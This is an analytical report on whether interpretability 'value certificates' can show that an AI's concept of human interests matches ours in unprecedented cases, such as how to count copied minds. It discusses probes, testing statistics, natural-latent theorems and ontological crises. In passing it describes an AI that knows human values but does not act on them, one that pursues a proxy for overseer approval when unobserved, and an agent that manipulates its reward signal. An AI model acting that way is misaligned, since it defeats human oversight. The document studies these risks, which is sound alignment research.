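# Whether an AI's Concept of Human Interests Would Match Ours in Decisions Without Precedent

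## What a value certificate claims and what makes a decision unprecedented

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the system performs well on its training tasks. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network comes to represent, and often they do not know what it represents. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by examining what happens inside a network while it works. Since about 2024, they have been able to extract recognizable concepts from models with billions of these numbers.

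A value certificate is a documented claim, based on inspecting a model's internals, that the model holds and acts on a stated concept of human interests. If the field matures, inspectors might one day examine an AI that is about to steer much of a civilization's affairs. They would look for its internal concept of human interests, meaning whatever inside it sorts situations the way the phrase "human interests" sorts them for us. If they compared this concept with people's judgments on thousands of cases and found no disagreement, they could publish the result as a value certificate.

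The inspectors can work only with familiar cases, meaning cases of a kind on which people already have settled judgments and could test the model. An AI with that much responsibility would also meet unprecedented cases, which differ from all familiar ones in a way that may matter to the judgment. No two patients in a hospital queue are the same, but this alone does not make every triage decision unprecedented. People often disagree about whether a difference matters, so inspectors cannot sort all future cases into familiar and unprecedented beforehand. The worth of a certificate depends on what happens when the AI extends its concept, that is, applies it beyond the cases it learned from.

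### How inspectors read a concept from a model

A language model turns each word or word fragment in a sentence into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites them. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explicitly assumes that the concept is present as a direction and that a researcher with labelled examples can find it.

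The tool for finding it is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. To build one for "harm", inspectors collect texts, label each one as describing harm or not, run them all through the model and record the activations. The model itself stays frozen. Then they fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are weights that the fitting adjusts, and $g$ converts the resulting score into a prediction. This is the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give for a linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept, $W$ amounts to a single direction, and the prediction depends on how far along it the point lies. If the probe also sorts texts it has not seen, the inspectors know that the activations carry information about harm.

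Inspectors who use a probe know less than it may seem. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of early work that used probes to test whether networks track grammar, found several methodological weaknesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names two: probes need carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and they detect correlations when the inspector wants causes. If every harmful example in the labelled set happens to involve a bodily injury, the fitted direction may track injury rather than harm in general. A flexible enough probe may also fit patterns that are not there. One check is to train a probe on the same inputs with random labels. Only performance above this baseline counts as evidence.

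Even a real signal may play no part in what the model does. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Inspectors therefore have to intervene. In a technique known as amnesic probing they subtract from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

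and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was probably relying on that information, provided the subtraction did not damage other concepts too. If it does not, the question stays open, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A related technique transplants the component along $w$ from one input's activations into another's and checks whether the output shifts accordingly.

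A certificate could thus combine three findings: the model's activations carry the concept, the model uses it, and its verdicts (its answers on how the concept applies to a case) agree with ours on every case tested. Barez and colleagues would not accept the first alone, because they list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes. The discussion here assumes that the inspectors have established all three.

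### Copies of minds and the division of space

Minds that run as software would be easy to copy, which could cause problems for rules that give every person an equal claim. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if fast-reproducing digital minds had as strong a claim to a basic income as biological humans, an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to live. They add in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original.

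In this report's running example, a thousand people hold equal claims to the resources of a region of space, and an AI administers the division. One of them has her mind scanned and runs 999 exact copies of it. The AI must then decide whether there are still 1,000 claimants, which leaves her with 0.1% of the resources, or 1,999, which gives her and her copies just over half.

The answer depends on what the AI has learned to count as a person. It might count living human bodies, separate streams of experience, or distinct sets of memories and character. In ordinary life these three concepts nearly always give the same number, and even identical twins count as two people under all three. For the copies, they give different numbers. If bodies count, the woman keeps her share and the copies have none. If streams of experience count, there are 1,999 claimants. If memories and character count,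 she and the copies are a single claimant at the moment of copying, but an hour later, after each has had different experiences, it is harder to say how many claimants there are.

People are already arguing about a version of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, has an epilogue in which people hold tradable property in distant galaxies. A critical post on LessWrong, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, proposed instead to allocate nearby space now and leave later shells to some future contest or civic process. A commenter objected that people could break the scheme by cloning themselves, and the reply was that clones of an entity could count as part of the same entity. This one-sentence patch to an allocation rule settles a question on which the three concepts of a person disagree.

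Rules of this sort can work without settling who counts as a person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, the law might make the creator of duplicates share her one vote with them. But an AI responsible for human interests would still have to judge whether deleting a copy to free up hardware ends a person's life. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure towards frequent deletions.

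It is less certain that an AI would have to decide such things alone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends postponing decisions about space governance to avoid forcing civilization onto one path. Others expect to rely on AI for the hard parts. A comment on the Alignment Forum post of the scenario *ai 2040 plan a* quotes its supplement on space as leaving the precise bounds of torture and slavery to reflection by advanced AI.

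### Four ways a sound test can mislead

Even if the certificate was honest and careful, the AI could still reach a verdict on the copies that we would have no reason to accept. Several faults could cause this, and inspectors would need different methods to detect them.

The AI may hold a different concept from ours that agrees with it on every tested case. For example, it might count streams of experience where we count memories and character, and three thousand cases about ordinary people would not distinguish the two. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes an AI guided by "schmonesty", a somewhat inhuman concept that overlaps heavily with honesty. He thinks such an AI could still be honest enough in the cases that matter. Similarly, two directions in activation space that nearly coincide will still sort some inputs differently, at a rate that experiments can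 measure. The remedy is to find test cases where the rival concepts give different answers, which requires someone to have thought of the rivals.

Trouble can also come from a change in the AI's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. Its concept of a person may have been sound when its world contained human beings, each with one body and one life. Suppose it later comes to model minds as computations that can pause, fork, merge and run at a thousand times the old speed. Its ontology may no longer include "a person", and something has to determine which of the new entities inherit the protection that persons had. The inspectors certified a concept that belonged to the earlier ontology. In a footnote, Carlsmith doubts that there is always a true answer about whether a concept still applies after such a shift. He suspects that this partly depends on whether we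 are disposed to keep using the concept or drop it.

Our own concept may also fail to settle the case of the copies, since nobody has yet had to use it there. Inspecting the AI cannot fix this, because the gap is in our concept. Carlsmith suggests such gaps may be less worrying because, when it is unclear whether something falls under a concept we value, the features that make it a borderline case often make it matter less too. One example is a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation that may or may not be alive. This reasoning fits the copies poorly, because each of them remembers a childhood and can fear deletion, and half the region depends on the count.

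Finally, the AI may represent our concept accurately and still not act on it. Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to reason about new cases as humans would from the disposition to do so. He takes disposition to be the harder problem, since a superintelligent system would know how we would extend our ethics but might not care. Inspectors can test for this on familiar cases with interventions such as amnesic probing. These show that the concept influenced the model's behaviour in those cases, but not that it would still do so in a decision where the stakes or the AI's options are far greater.

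### What "matching ours" could mean

Each of these faults involves a comparison with us, and "ours" is ambiguous. An AI could match our present verdicts, the answers people would give today if asked. It could match the verdicts we would endorse in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and adjusting our principles and intuitions until they fit together. Or it could match a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, now or later.

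People's current judgments can differ from their later ones even on familiar questions. Carlsmith's example is someone who thinks eating meat is fine and later decides it is wrong. For the copies, the difference could be wide. If a poll were held tomorrow, a large majority might favor treating the copies as property, but the same voters might think otherwise after ten years of working beside them.

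Inspectors can collect people's present verdicts, but using these as the final standard would bind the AI to opinions that people formed with no experience of the thing judged. A moral truth independent of us would be the best standard if we had access to it, but inspectors cannot check a model against answers that nobody has, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that ethics has no objectively correct answers. He asks that AIs extend concepts in ways we would endorse on reflection. The working standard here is the same, so the AI's verdict matches ours when we would endorse it on reflection.

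One problem with this choice is that different people may reach different conclusions on reflection, in which case the standard has to specify whose reflection counts. Another is that most of the reflection has not happened yet, so inspectors can only compare the AI with people's present judgments about familiar cases and hope that reflection would not change most of them. That hope is reasonable where judgments have been stable for a long time, but there is no stable judgment about the copies.

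### How much a clean test result can prove

Leave these difficulties aside and suppose that each test case has a right answer. The inspectors draw $n$ cases at random from some population of cases and find no mismatch between the AI's verdict and ours. If the true mismatch rate is $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that remains credible at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 0.05. Then $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$,

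$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So 3,000 clean cases give an upper bound of 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 clean cases in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and described it as valid for $n$ above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers at this confidence level takes 299 clean prompts.

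A bound of 0.1% still allows a thousand mismatches in every million decisions, so it is less reassuring for an AI that makes a great many. Tightening the bound takes a lot of testing. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% by a factor of only 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence.

The larger limit comes from the words "drawn at random from some population". The bound holds only for further cases from that same population. Suppose that 1% of the AI's later decisions are of a kind the test population did not contain, such as the division among the copies. Statisticians call this a distribution shift. The test does not constrain the mismatch rate on these decisions, which could be anywhere from zero to 100%. In the worst case the overall rate is $0.99 \times 0.1\% + 1\%$, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times what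 a reader of the certificate would expect, and the extra mismatches would all be in the untested kind of decision. Testing a hundred times as many familiar cases would shrink the first term of that sum but not the second.

Better statistics do not remove the limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a system's next output will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop when it is low enough. The bound covers new failures on the same sort of input, not on unprecedented input. The basic method draws every test input from a fixed distribution that represents actual use, and the extended version allows test inputs to differ from actual use only where the shift is known.

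Inspectors cannot make a certificate cover everything the AI could ever meet just by defining the population that broadly. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues, for open-ended conversations with language models, that specifying a mathematical distribution does not establish that future interactions will follow it. Certifiers of automated cars name the roads, weather and traffic in which a car's record counts, and ask for fresh evidence beyond them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues from this practice that the domain is part of the claim itself, not a qualification added later. A value certificate written to that rule would name the kinds of case it covers. If it rested on 3,000 clean verdicts about people with one body each, it would cover only such people.

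The inspectors could also write 3,000 cases about copies and test the AI on those. To score it, they would need our verdicts, but they could collect only the present opinions of people who have never met a copy. A clean run would bound how often the AI departs from those opinions.

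## Theorems on when one mind's concepts translate into another's

Inspectors could rely less on test cases if they had a general reason to expect the AI's concepts to match ours. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed one in his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds modelling the same world come to use much the same high-level concepts.

A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the machine will do requires only the gear's angle. Tracking the atoms would take far more work without improving the prediction. So any mind with limited memory, whether it runs on neurons or chips, has a reason to keep the angle and drop the atoms. If most high-level concepts are like this, they depend mainly on the world, and an AI that models the same world will probably acquire them too. In an imagined dialogue quoted in *Introduction: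 Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes Wentworth's hope as the discovery of a "common format to concepts". People could use such a format to understand an advanced AI's concepts and perhaps choose which ones it should optimize for.

Everyday evidence supports some convergence between different minds' concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A baby who had to consider every possible way of sorting the world could not do this, so babies must rule out most candidate meanings before they hear the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to arrive at similar internal representations. But two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have quite different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.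 Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when convergence is guaranteed despite this problem.

### Two agents who make the same predictions

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who know their environment so well that they would offer the same odds on any bet. Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a complicated neural network. No bet can reveal this difference, and the question is whether Alice's concept of the die's bias corresponds to anything in Bob's model.

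To make this exact, take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which both agents can observe. They might be two places or two periods of time. Each agent $i$ has a model $M^i$ with a latent $\Lambda^i$, a hidden variable that the agent uses to explain what it observes. Wentworth and Lorell assume first that the two agents make the same predictions about the observables:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B].$$

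They also assume that each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts. They call this condition mediation:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda^i] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda^i]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda^i].$$

A die's bias satisfies this condition, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about a second batch of rolls by looking at the first.

The other condition is redundancy, which requires that each part of the world be enough on its own to work out the latent:

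$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense because any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

By Theorem 1, if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. To prove the exact case, fix a value of $\Lambda$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But redundancy means both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself and cannot vary. $\Lambda'$ therefore has a single value for each value of $\Lambda$. Informally, any information that both parts of the world carry must be contained in the variable that mediates between them.

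The theorem survives some error in these two conditions. Let $\varepsilon_{med}$ be the error in mediation and $\varepsilon_{red}$ the error in redundancy, both in bits. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red},$$

where the left side is a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains on average for someone who knows $\Lambda$. For a yes-or-no question, zero bits means that the answer is certain and one bit means that it is a coin toss.

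Under Theorem 2, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. Theorem 1 shows that naturalness is sufficient. It is also necessary, because Bob could use the raw observation $X_1$ as his latent. This mediates, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well, and these two requirements together are redundancy. The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise a constant would qualify, as it contains no information and is therefore a function of any latent.

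If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason to expect natural latents in many minds. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system that must pass the information for its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across them, so a system that must not depend on any single input will tend to track it.

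### The temperature of a gas and the bias of a coin

The standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium in a container, the temperature can be estimated very precisely from either of two well-separated chunks, which gives redundancy. Because the molecules move chaotically, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the other, which gives mediation. If an alien physicist made the same predictions about both chunks as we do, and had a model that explained everything connecting them, that model would have to contain something from which we could calculate temperature.

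In the second example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, so the mediation error is 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error as 0.058 bits, so by Theorem 1 the bias fixes the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. They leave it as an exercise to show that more careful bookkeeping brings this down to 0.058.

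Their check on this number shows that the error comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up 6% of all coins, and for them the median is close to a toss-up, or one bit of uncertainty, which averages to 0.06 bits over all coins. For the other 94%, the two batches almost always agree.

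Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from each observable and the observables are independent once that quantity is known.

### Looking for observables that fix "human interests"

Theorem 1 alone is enough to certify that a human concept can be translated from an AI's. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* says that if the AI's latent mediates and the human latent is redundant, people can in principle work out the variable they care about from the AI's latent. To apply this to human interests, someone has to name two observables, each of which determines the concept on its own.

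An earlier explainer, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, suggests how to look for natural latents, using the example of two random sets of a thousand or more dogs. Each set is large enough to reveal the general statistical properties of dogs, and given those properties the two sets are roughly independent, so "what dogs are generally like" is approximately a natural latent. The same can be done with people, by recording what the members of each of two random groups of a hundred thousand choose, complain about, go to court over and grieve for. Either group's record would show that people avoid pain, want their children to live and resent humiliation. By Theorem 1, an AI that fully explained what the two records have in common would have a model from which these general facts follow, even if its internal workings were otherwise nothing like a human mind.

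This result is valuable and probably covers most of what people mean by human interests in ordinary life. But neither group contains a copied person, so although the records might show how strongly people care about survival, they could not show whether a copy of the woman in the running example is a second claimant or the same one.

One could extend the analysis to copied minds by dividing the world by time. Let $X_1$ be the human record up to the first copying of a mind, and $X_2$ the record of the century afterwards. Redundancy then requires that the earlier record alone determine how the concept applies to copies. If people would settle that question only by living alongside copies, redundancy fails and Theorem 1 does not apply. Assuming redundancy here therefore means assuming most of what the certificate was supposed to establish.

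Even the later record may not be enough. The same commenter says the remaining challenge is that humans often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. Whether a copy has experiences may be one of them, since a recording of her begging not to be deleted could look the same either way.

Even if the AI's latent determines our concept, inspectors may not be able to find that concept inside the AI. The proof of Theorem 2 lets Bob use a raw observation as his latent. A mind that stored the whole of one record without summarizing it would therefore satisfy the theorem, but its activations might have no direction for a probe to detect. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. When a reader asked about applications to safety, the reply on LessWrong was that anyone trying to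 apply the results directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

### The guarantee under a shared distribution

The theorems' results are all relative to the distribution that the two agents share. If that distribution gives copied minds a probability of zero, then counting people by bodies, by streams of experience, or by memories and character gives the same number with probability one. Under the theorems, the three concepts are therefore a single latent, so if one is natural, the others are too, and each translates perfectly into the rest. The three counts still differ for copied minds, because agreement with probability one does not constrain cases of probability zero.

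A more realistic distribution would give copying some small probability $q$. The approximate version of the theorem bounds an average over all cases, and rare cases contribute little to an average. For any class of cases with probability $q$,

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \ge q \cdot H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B, \text{class}).$$

So if the overall error is at most $\varepsilon$, the uncertainty within the class could be as high as $\varepsilon / q$. Suppose 1% of cases concern copies, and the AI's latent leaves our yes-or-no verdicts on them completely undetermined, at one bit each. This adds only 0.01 bits to the total. A proof that the AI's concept fixed ours to within 0.01 bits would not rule this out, even though that bound is nearly six times tighter than the figure for Carol's coin. Keeping the uncertainty on copies to a tenth of a bit would require an overall bound of 0.001 bits, or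 a ten-millionth of a bit if copies made up one case in a million.

Carol's coins show this pattern, with 6% of them accounting for nearly all of the 0.058 bits. She can identify those coins in advance because she knows that the problem cases are near one half. But inspectors of a value certificate would not have a list of the problem cases.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the AI and people make the same predictions. They might in some unprecedented cases. If asked what a copy of the woman would do in her first hour, both would probably expect her to ask where she was, remember her childhood and object to deletion. They are much less likely to agree about what people will think of her claim after fifty years of living beside copies. Suppose a human panel gives even odds that people will accept the claim, while the AI, which models people better, puts the probability at 99.9%. Measured by the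 Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way to compare two probability distributions in bits, the gap is small, at just under one bit, but the theorem assumes it is zero.

### Predictions that nearly agree

A small gap between two minds' predictions can do a lot of damage to translation. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown this in 2024 with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In their example, someone sends a message of one million random bits through a channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel delivers the message perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it delivers a million unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, or roughly one in a quadrillion.

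Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, because 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them to the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, since in her model both ends of the channel contain it. Bob's is empty, since in his model the two ends share nothing. Both latents satisfy the naturality conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits. So a small divergence between two agents' predictions does not limit how far apart their concepts can be.

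Commenters on the post questioned how much this matters in practice. One doubted that a language model's training data and a person's experience differ the way Alice's and Bob's models do. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep two sets of concepts, one for each theory of the channel, and assign probabilities to them. A third asked whether robustness is desirable at all, since one decisive experiment can and should change how scientists divide up a subject.

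An unprecedented event, such as the first successful copying of a mind, could be the sort of evidence that moves an AI from one theory of persons to another. If people and the AI gave the rival theories slightly different weights beforehand, their concepts might match throughout the inspection and diverge soon afterwards.

Wentworth and Lorell have a partial remedy. They construct a particular natural latent by resampling each observable from the others, and prove that latents built this way stay close when the underlying distributions are close. They call their bound mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows. Their Solomonoff version of the theory, which uses the lengths of computer programs in place of probabilities, also tolerates approximate agreement. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a commenter reasoned that a fully robust version would imply an approximate translation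 between a superintelligence's concepts and ours in any area where it predicted not much better than people do. He was told that this was right, but that the theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement. Even a fully robust version would cover human interests only where the AI had no large advantage in predicting human beings, and an AI capable of steering a civilization might well have one.

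### What noise costs

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) clarifies how approximate shared concepts have to be by connecting natural latents to results in information theory from the 1970s. Suppose Alice sees a fair coin flip and Bob sees the same flip, except that one time in a hundred a fresh random flip replaces his. Their observations still share 0.955 of the original one bit. But if Alice and Bob must each compute something from their own observation and be certain of getting the same answer, the most they can extract falls from one bit to zero. With even this little noise, no variable that carries any information satisfies redundancy exactly.

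A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates how small the errors can be. It pictures two people watching one room through cameras in opposite corners, $X_A$ and $X_B$. For any concept $\Lambda$ they might share, each person's remainder is the part of it that the other camera would still reveal. Applying the chain rule for information to the two feeds gives an identity:

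$$\text{remainder}_A + \text{remainder}_B = I(\Lambda; X_A, X_B) - I(X_A; X_B) + I(X_A; X_B \mid \Lambda).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. The first two terms on the right together measure how much the concept contains beyond what the feeds share, and the last term is the mediation error. So a concept that explains all the agreement between the feeds usually has to contain extra detail that neither person can read from one feed alone.

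This identity holds for any pair of views. For views with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the post gives the exact minimum. A concept that explains all the agreement leaves a remainder on each side that rises towards half a bit as the two views become more alike, and is zero only when they are identical. Allowing some error of both kinds lowers the minimum to about a fifth of a bit. The post's measure includes only what the other view could still add, so the stricter error that Wentworth and Lorell use for redundancy is at least as large, and the minimum applies to it too.

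Two minds can have a remainder of half a bit and still agree closely. The post gives the example of a die with an unknown bias, where Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. Seeing Bob's run as well would double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however much data she already has. With a million rolls each, their estimates of the bias will be extremely close, but the remainder will still be half a bit. This remainder matters for fine distinctions, such as whether a die is fair to the fifth decimal place. A coarser question, like which of Carol's coins favour heads, has almost no remainder unless a coin is close to fair.

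This noise would not by itself prevent an AI and people from sharing a workable concept of human interests on familiar matters. It does make it impossible to certify that their concepts are identical, and it is unclear how close a borderline case has to be before the remaining difference affects the verdict. For the copies, the verdicts differ by 999 claimants, much more than this kind of noise would produce, so a mismatch there would more likely come from the AI having a different concept of a person.

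It is also an open question whether a natural latent in the strict, deterministic form exists wherever an approximate one exists in a looser, partly random form. When the 2025 paper came out, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that it does, but they later added that the proof had a "fatal flaw". They have offered a $500 bounty for a solution. The 2026 posts settle only the Gaussian case.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

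The theorems give conditions under which a concept is translatable, but they don't settle whether human values meet them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this question. Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Wentworth reads him as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%, and says a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that case.

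Wentworth argues that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, the AI could not robustly follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own concept of "humans" and would replace us with something that satisfied that concept using fewer resources. Interpretability would yield weak correlations that fail in new conditions, and a value certificate would be worth very little. Wentworth notes that this account is oversimplified. He takes Yudkowsky to expect that translations exist but are very long in the AI's internal language, so instilling a human concept would require extreme precision.

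Yudkowsky replied that he expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours more in some areas than in others. It would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since its ontology is likely to resemble ours where it only predicts the natural world. He expects more divergence in concepts to do with actions and what objects are good for, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that has no experience of effort might have no single notion of "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Martin Randall, commenting on the same post, observed that this view is much milder than Yudkowsky's 2022 description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

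The reflective test is harder to apply than it looks. Another commenter listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that do not depend on the user's own mind, but Randall disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may hold that two people were never married, while Randall would say that they were. "Person" seems to combine mind-dependent and mind-independent concepts. Counting living bodies is similar to counting apples, but whether we see a copy as the same person as the original may depend on how we remember, anticipate and fear for ourselves.

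*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, considers lasting convergence likely for concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs and tables, because a more advanced system may have no better way to pick them out. It considers convergence less likely for concepts in fundamental physics, which people themselves keep replacing with better ones. The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would need without the game. The concept of a claimant to a share of space resources partly resembles that of a pawn. People would define it in order to run an allocation, and there may be no fact that forces every mind to define it the same way.

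Variation between human cultures supports the same conclusion. All people have nearly the same brain and live on the same planet, but societies have disagreed for centuries about what the living owe to the dead, whose consent a marriage requires and how far a family's interests override those of its members. If minds this similar diverge, an AI might diverge much further. Wentworth has said that arguments of this kind are his main reason to doubt that human values are a natural abstraction. He distinguishes values from the things people value, such as trees, bodies and other people, and has put the probability that those things are natural abstractions at 85% or more. Concepts can also differ simply because the data differ. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they acquire one as soon as they visit a snowy place.

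In terms of the theorems, $X_1$ could be the record of one culture and $X_2$ the record of another. Redundancy would then keep only what can be learned from either record alone. That would include hunger, injury and the death of a child, but exclude most disputed matters. The resulting concept could still be useful for an AI to have, and inspectors could check it against almost anyone's judgment. But people would probably decide about copies by drawing on rules about inheritance, kinship and personal identity. These rules vary a good deal between cultures, so the shared concept might settle little about copies.

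### Predicting our verdicts and aiming at our interests

Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Yudkowsky, makes an optimistic argument that an AI's model of the world should include a representation of human values, even if those values depend on human minds. He reasons that an AI that has to predict people will find it efficient to model them as pursuing goals. When another commenter objects that people's stated values differ from what they pursue, Bushnaq answers that an AI would need to represent both. He compares this to predicting students' errors on a mathematics problem, which is much easier for someone who knows the correct answer.

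Wentworth, arguing against his own best guess, suggests a way this could fail. An AI might simulate the world in terms of quantum fields. It could predict every word a person will speak without using the concept of a person, and it would have no incentive to switch to our concepts, since the simulation would predict better. Another commenter considers what would happen if developers trained such an AI to act as human overseers would approve. The AI could predict the overseers' reactions correctly while they were present. Once it acted where no overseer existed, "what a human would accept" would have to refer to something in its own model, which might be a physical pattern that had accompanied approval during training. No real computer could run the simulation, but the example shows that accurate prediction of our verdicts on familiar cases does not by itself establish what an AI will use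 in place of those verdicts on unfamiliar ones.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree more on whether an AI that had the right concept would also act on it. Neither expects current training methods to reliably point an AI at a concept its developers have chosen, even if the AI has that concept. Carlsmith is more hopeful in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He notes that current models must understand concepts such as honesty very early in their development, which makes it more likely that these concepts will shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not attach early animals' desires to genetic fitness, because the animals had no concept of it.

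Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish the AI's model of what people would say about a case from the concept of human interests that guides its decisions. On familiar cases, the two will nearly always give the same answer. On the copies, the model might reproduce the majority opinion of the day, while the concept guiding its decisions could give any of the answers that follow from the rival concepts of a person.

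Training has the same difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies how to get an AI to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe. It calls a variable latent for an agent if the agent has no immediate access to it when making a decision. A training objective cannot depend directly on variables that are latent for the developers, so they cannot check the AI's answers about those variables against the truth. For example, developers can usually observe how many bodies are in a room, but not whether deleting a copy ends a life.

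## Theory of what becomes of a goal when its world model is replaced

The theorems on natural latents are about two minds that model the world at the same time. An AI can have a similar translation problem between its own old and new models, if it adopts a better model that lacks the terms in which its goal was defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent starts with a classical model of physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move. It then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent still has the goal, but it cannot tell which states of the new model satisfy it, so it cannot plan.

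Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and maximizes the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the designers want in the world, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces it. He prefers to keep the goal about the world and translate it into the new model.

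### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$, which has one column for each starting state. The new state then produces an observation with probabilities given by a further matrix $A$. De Blanc assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when its model changes.

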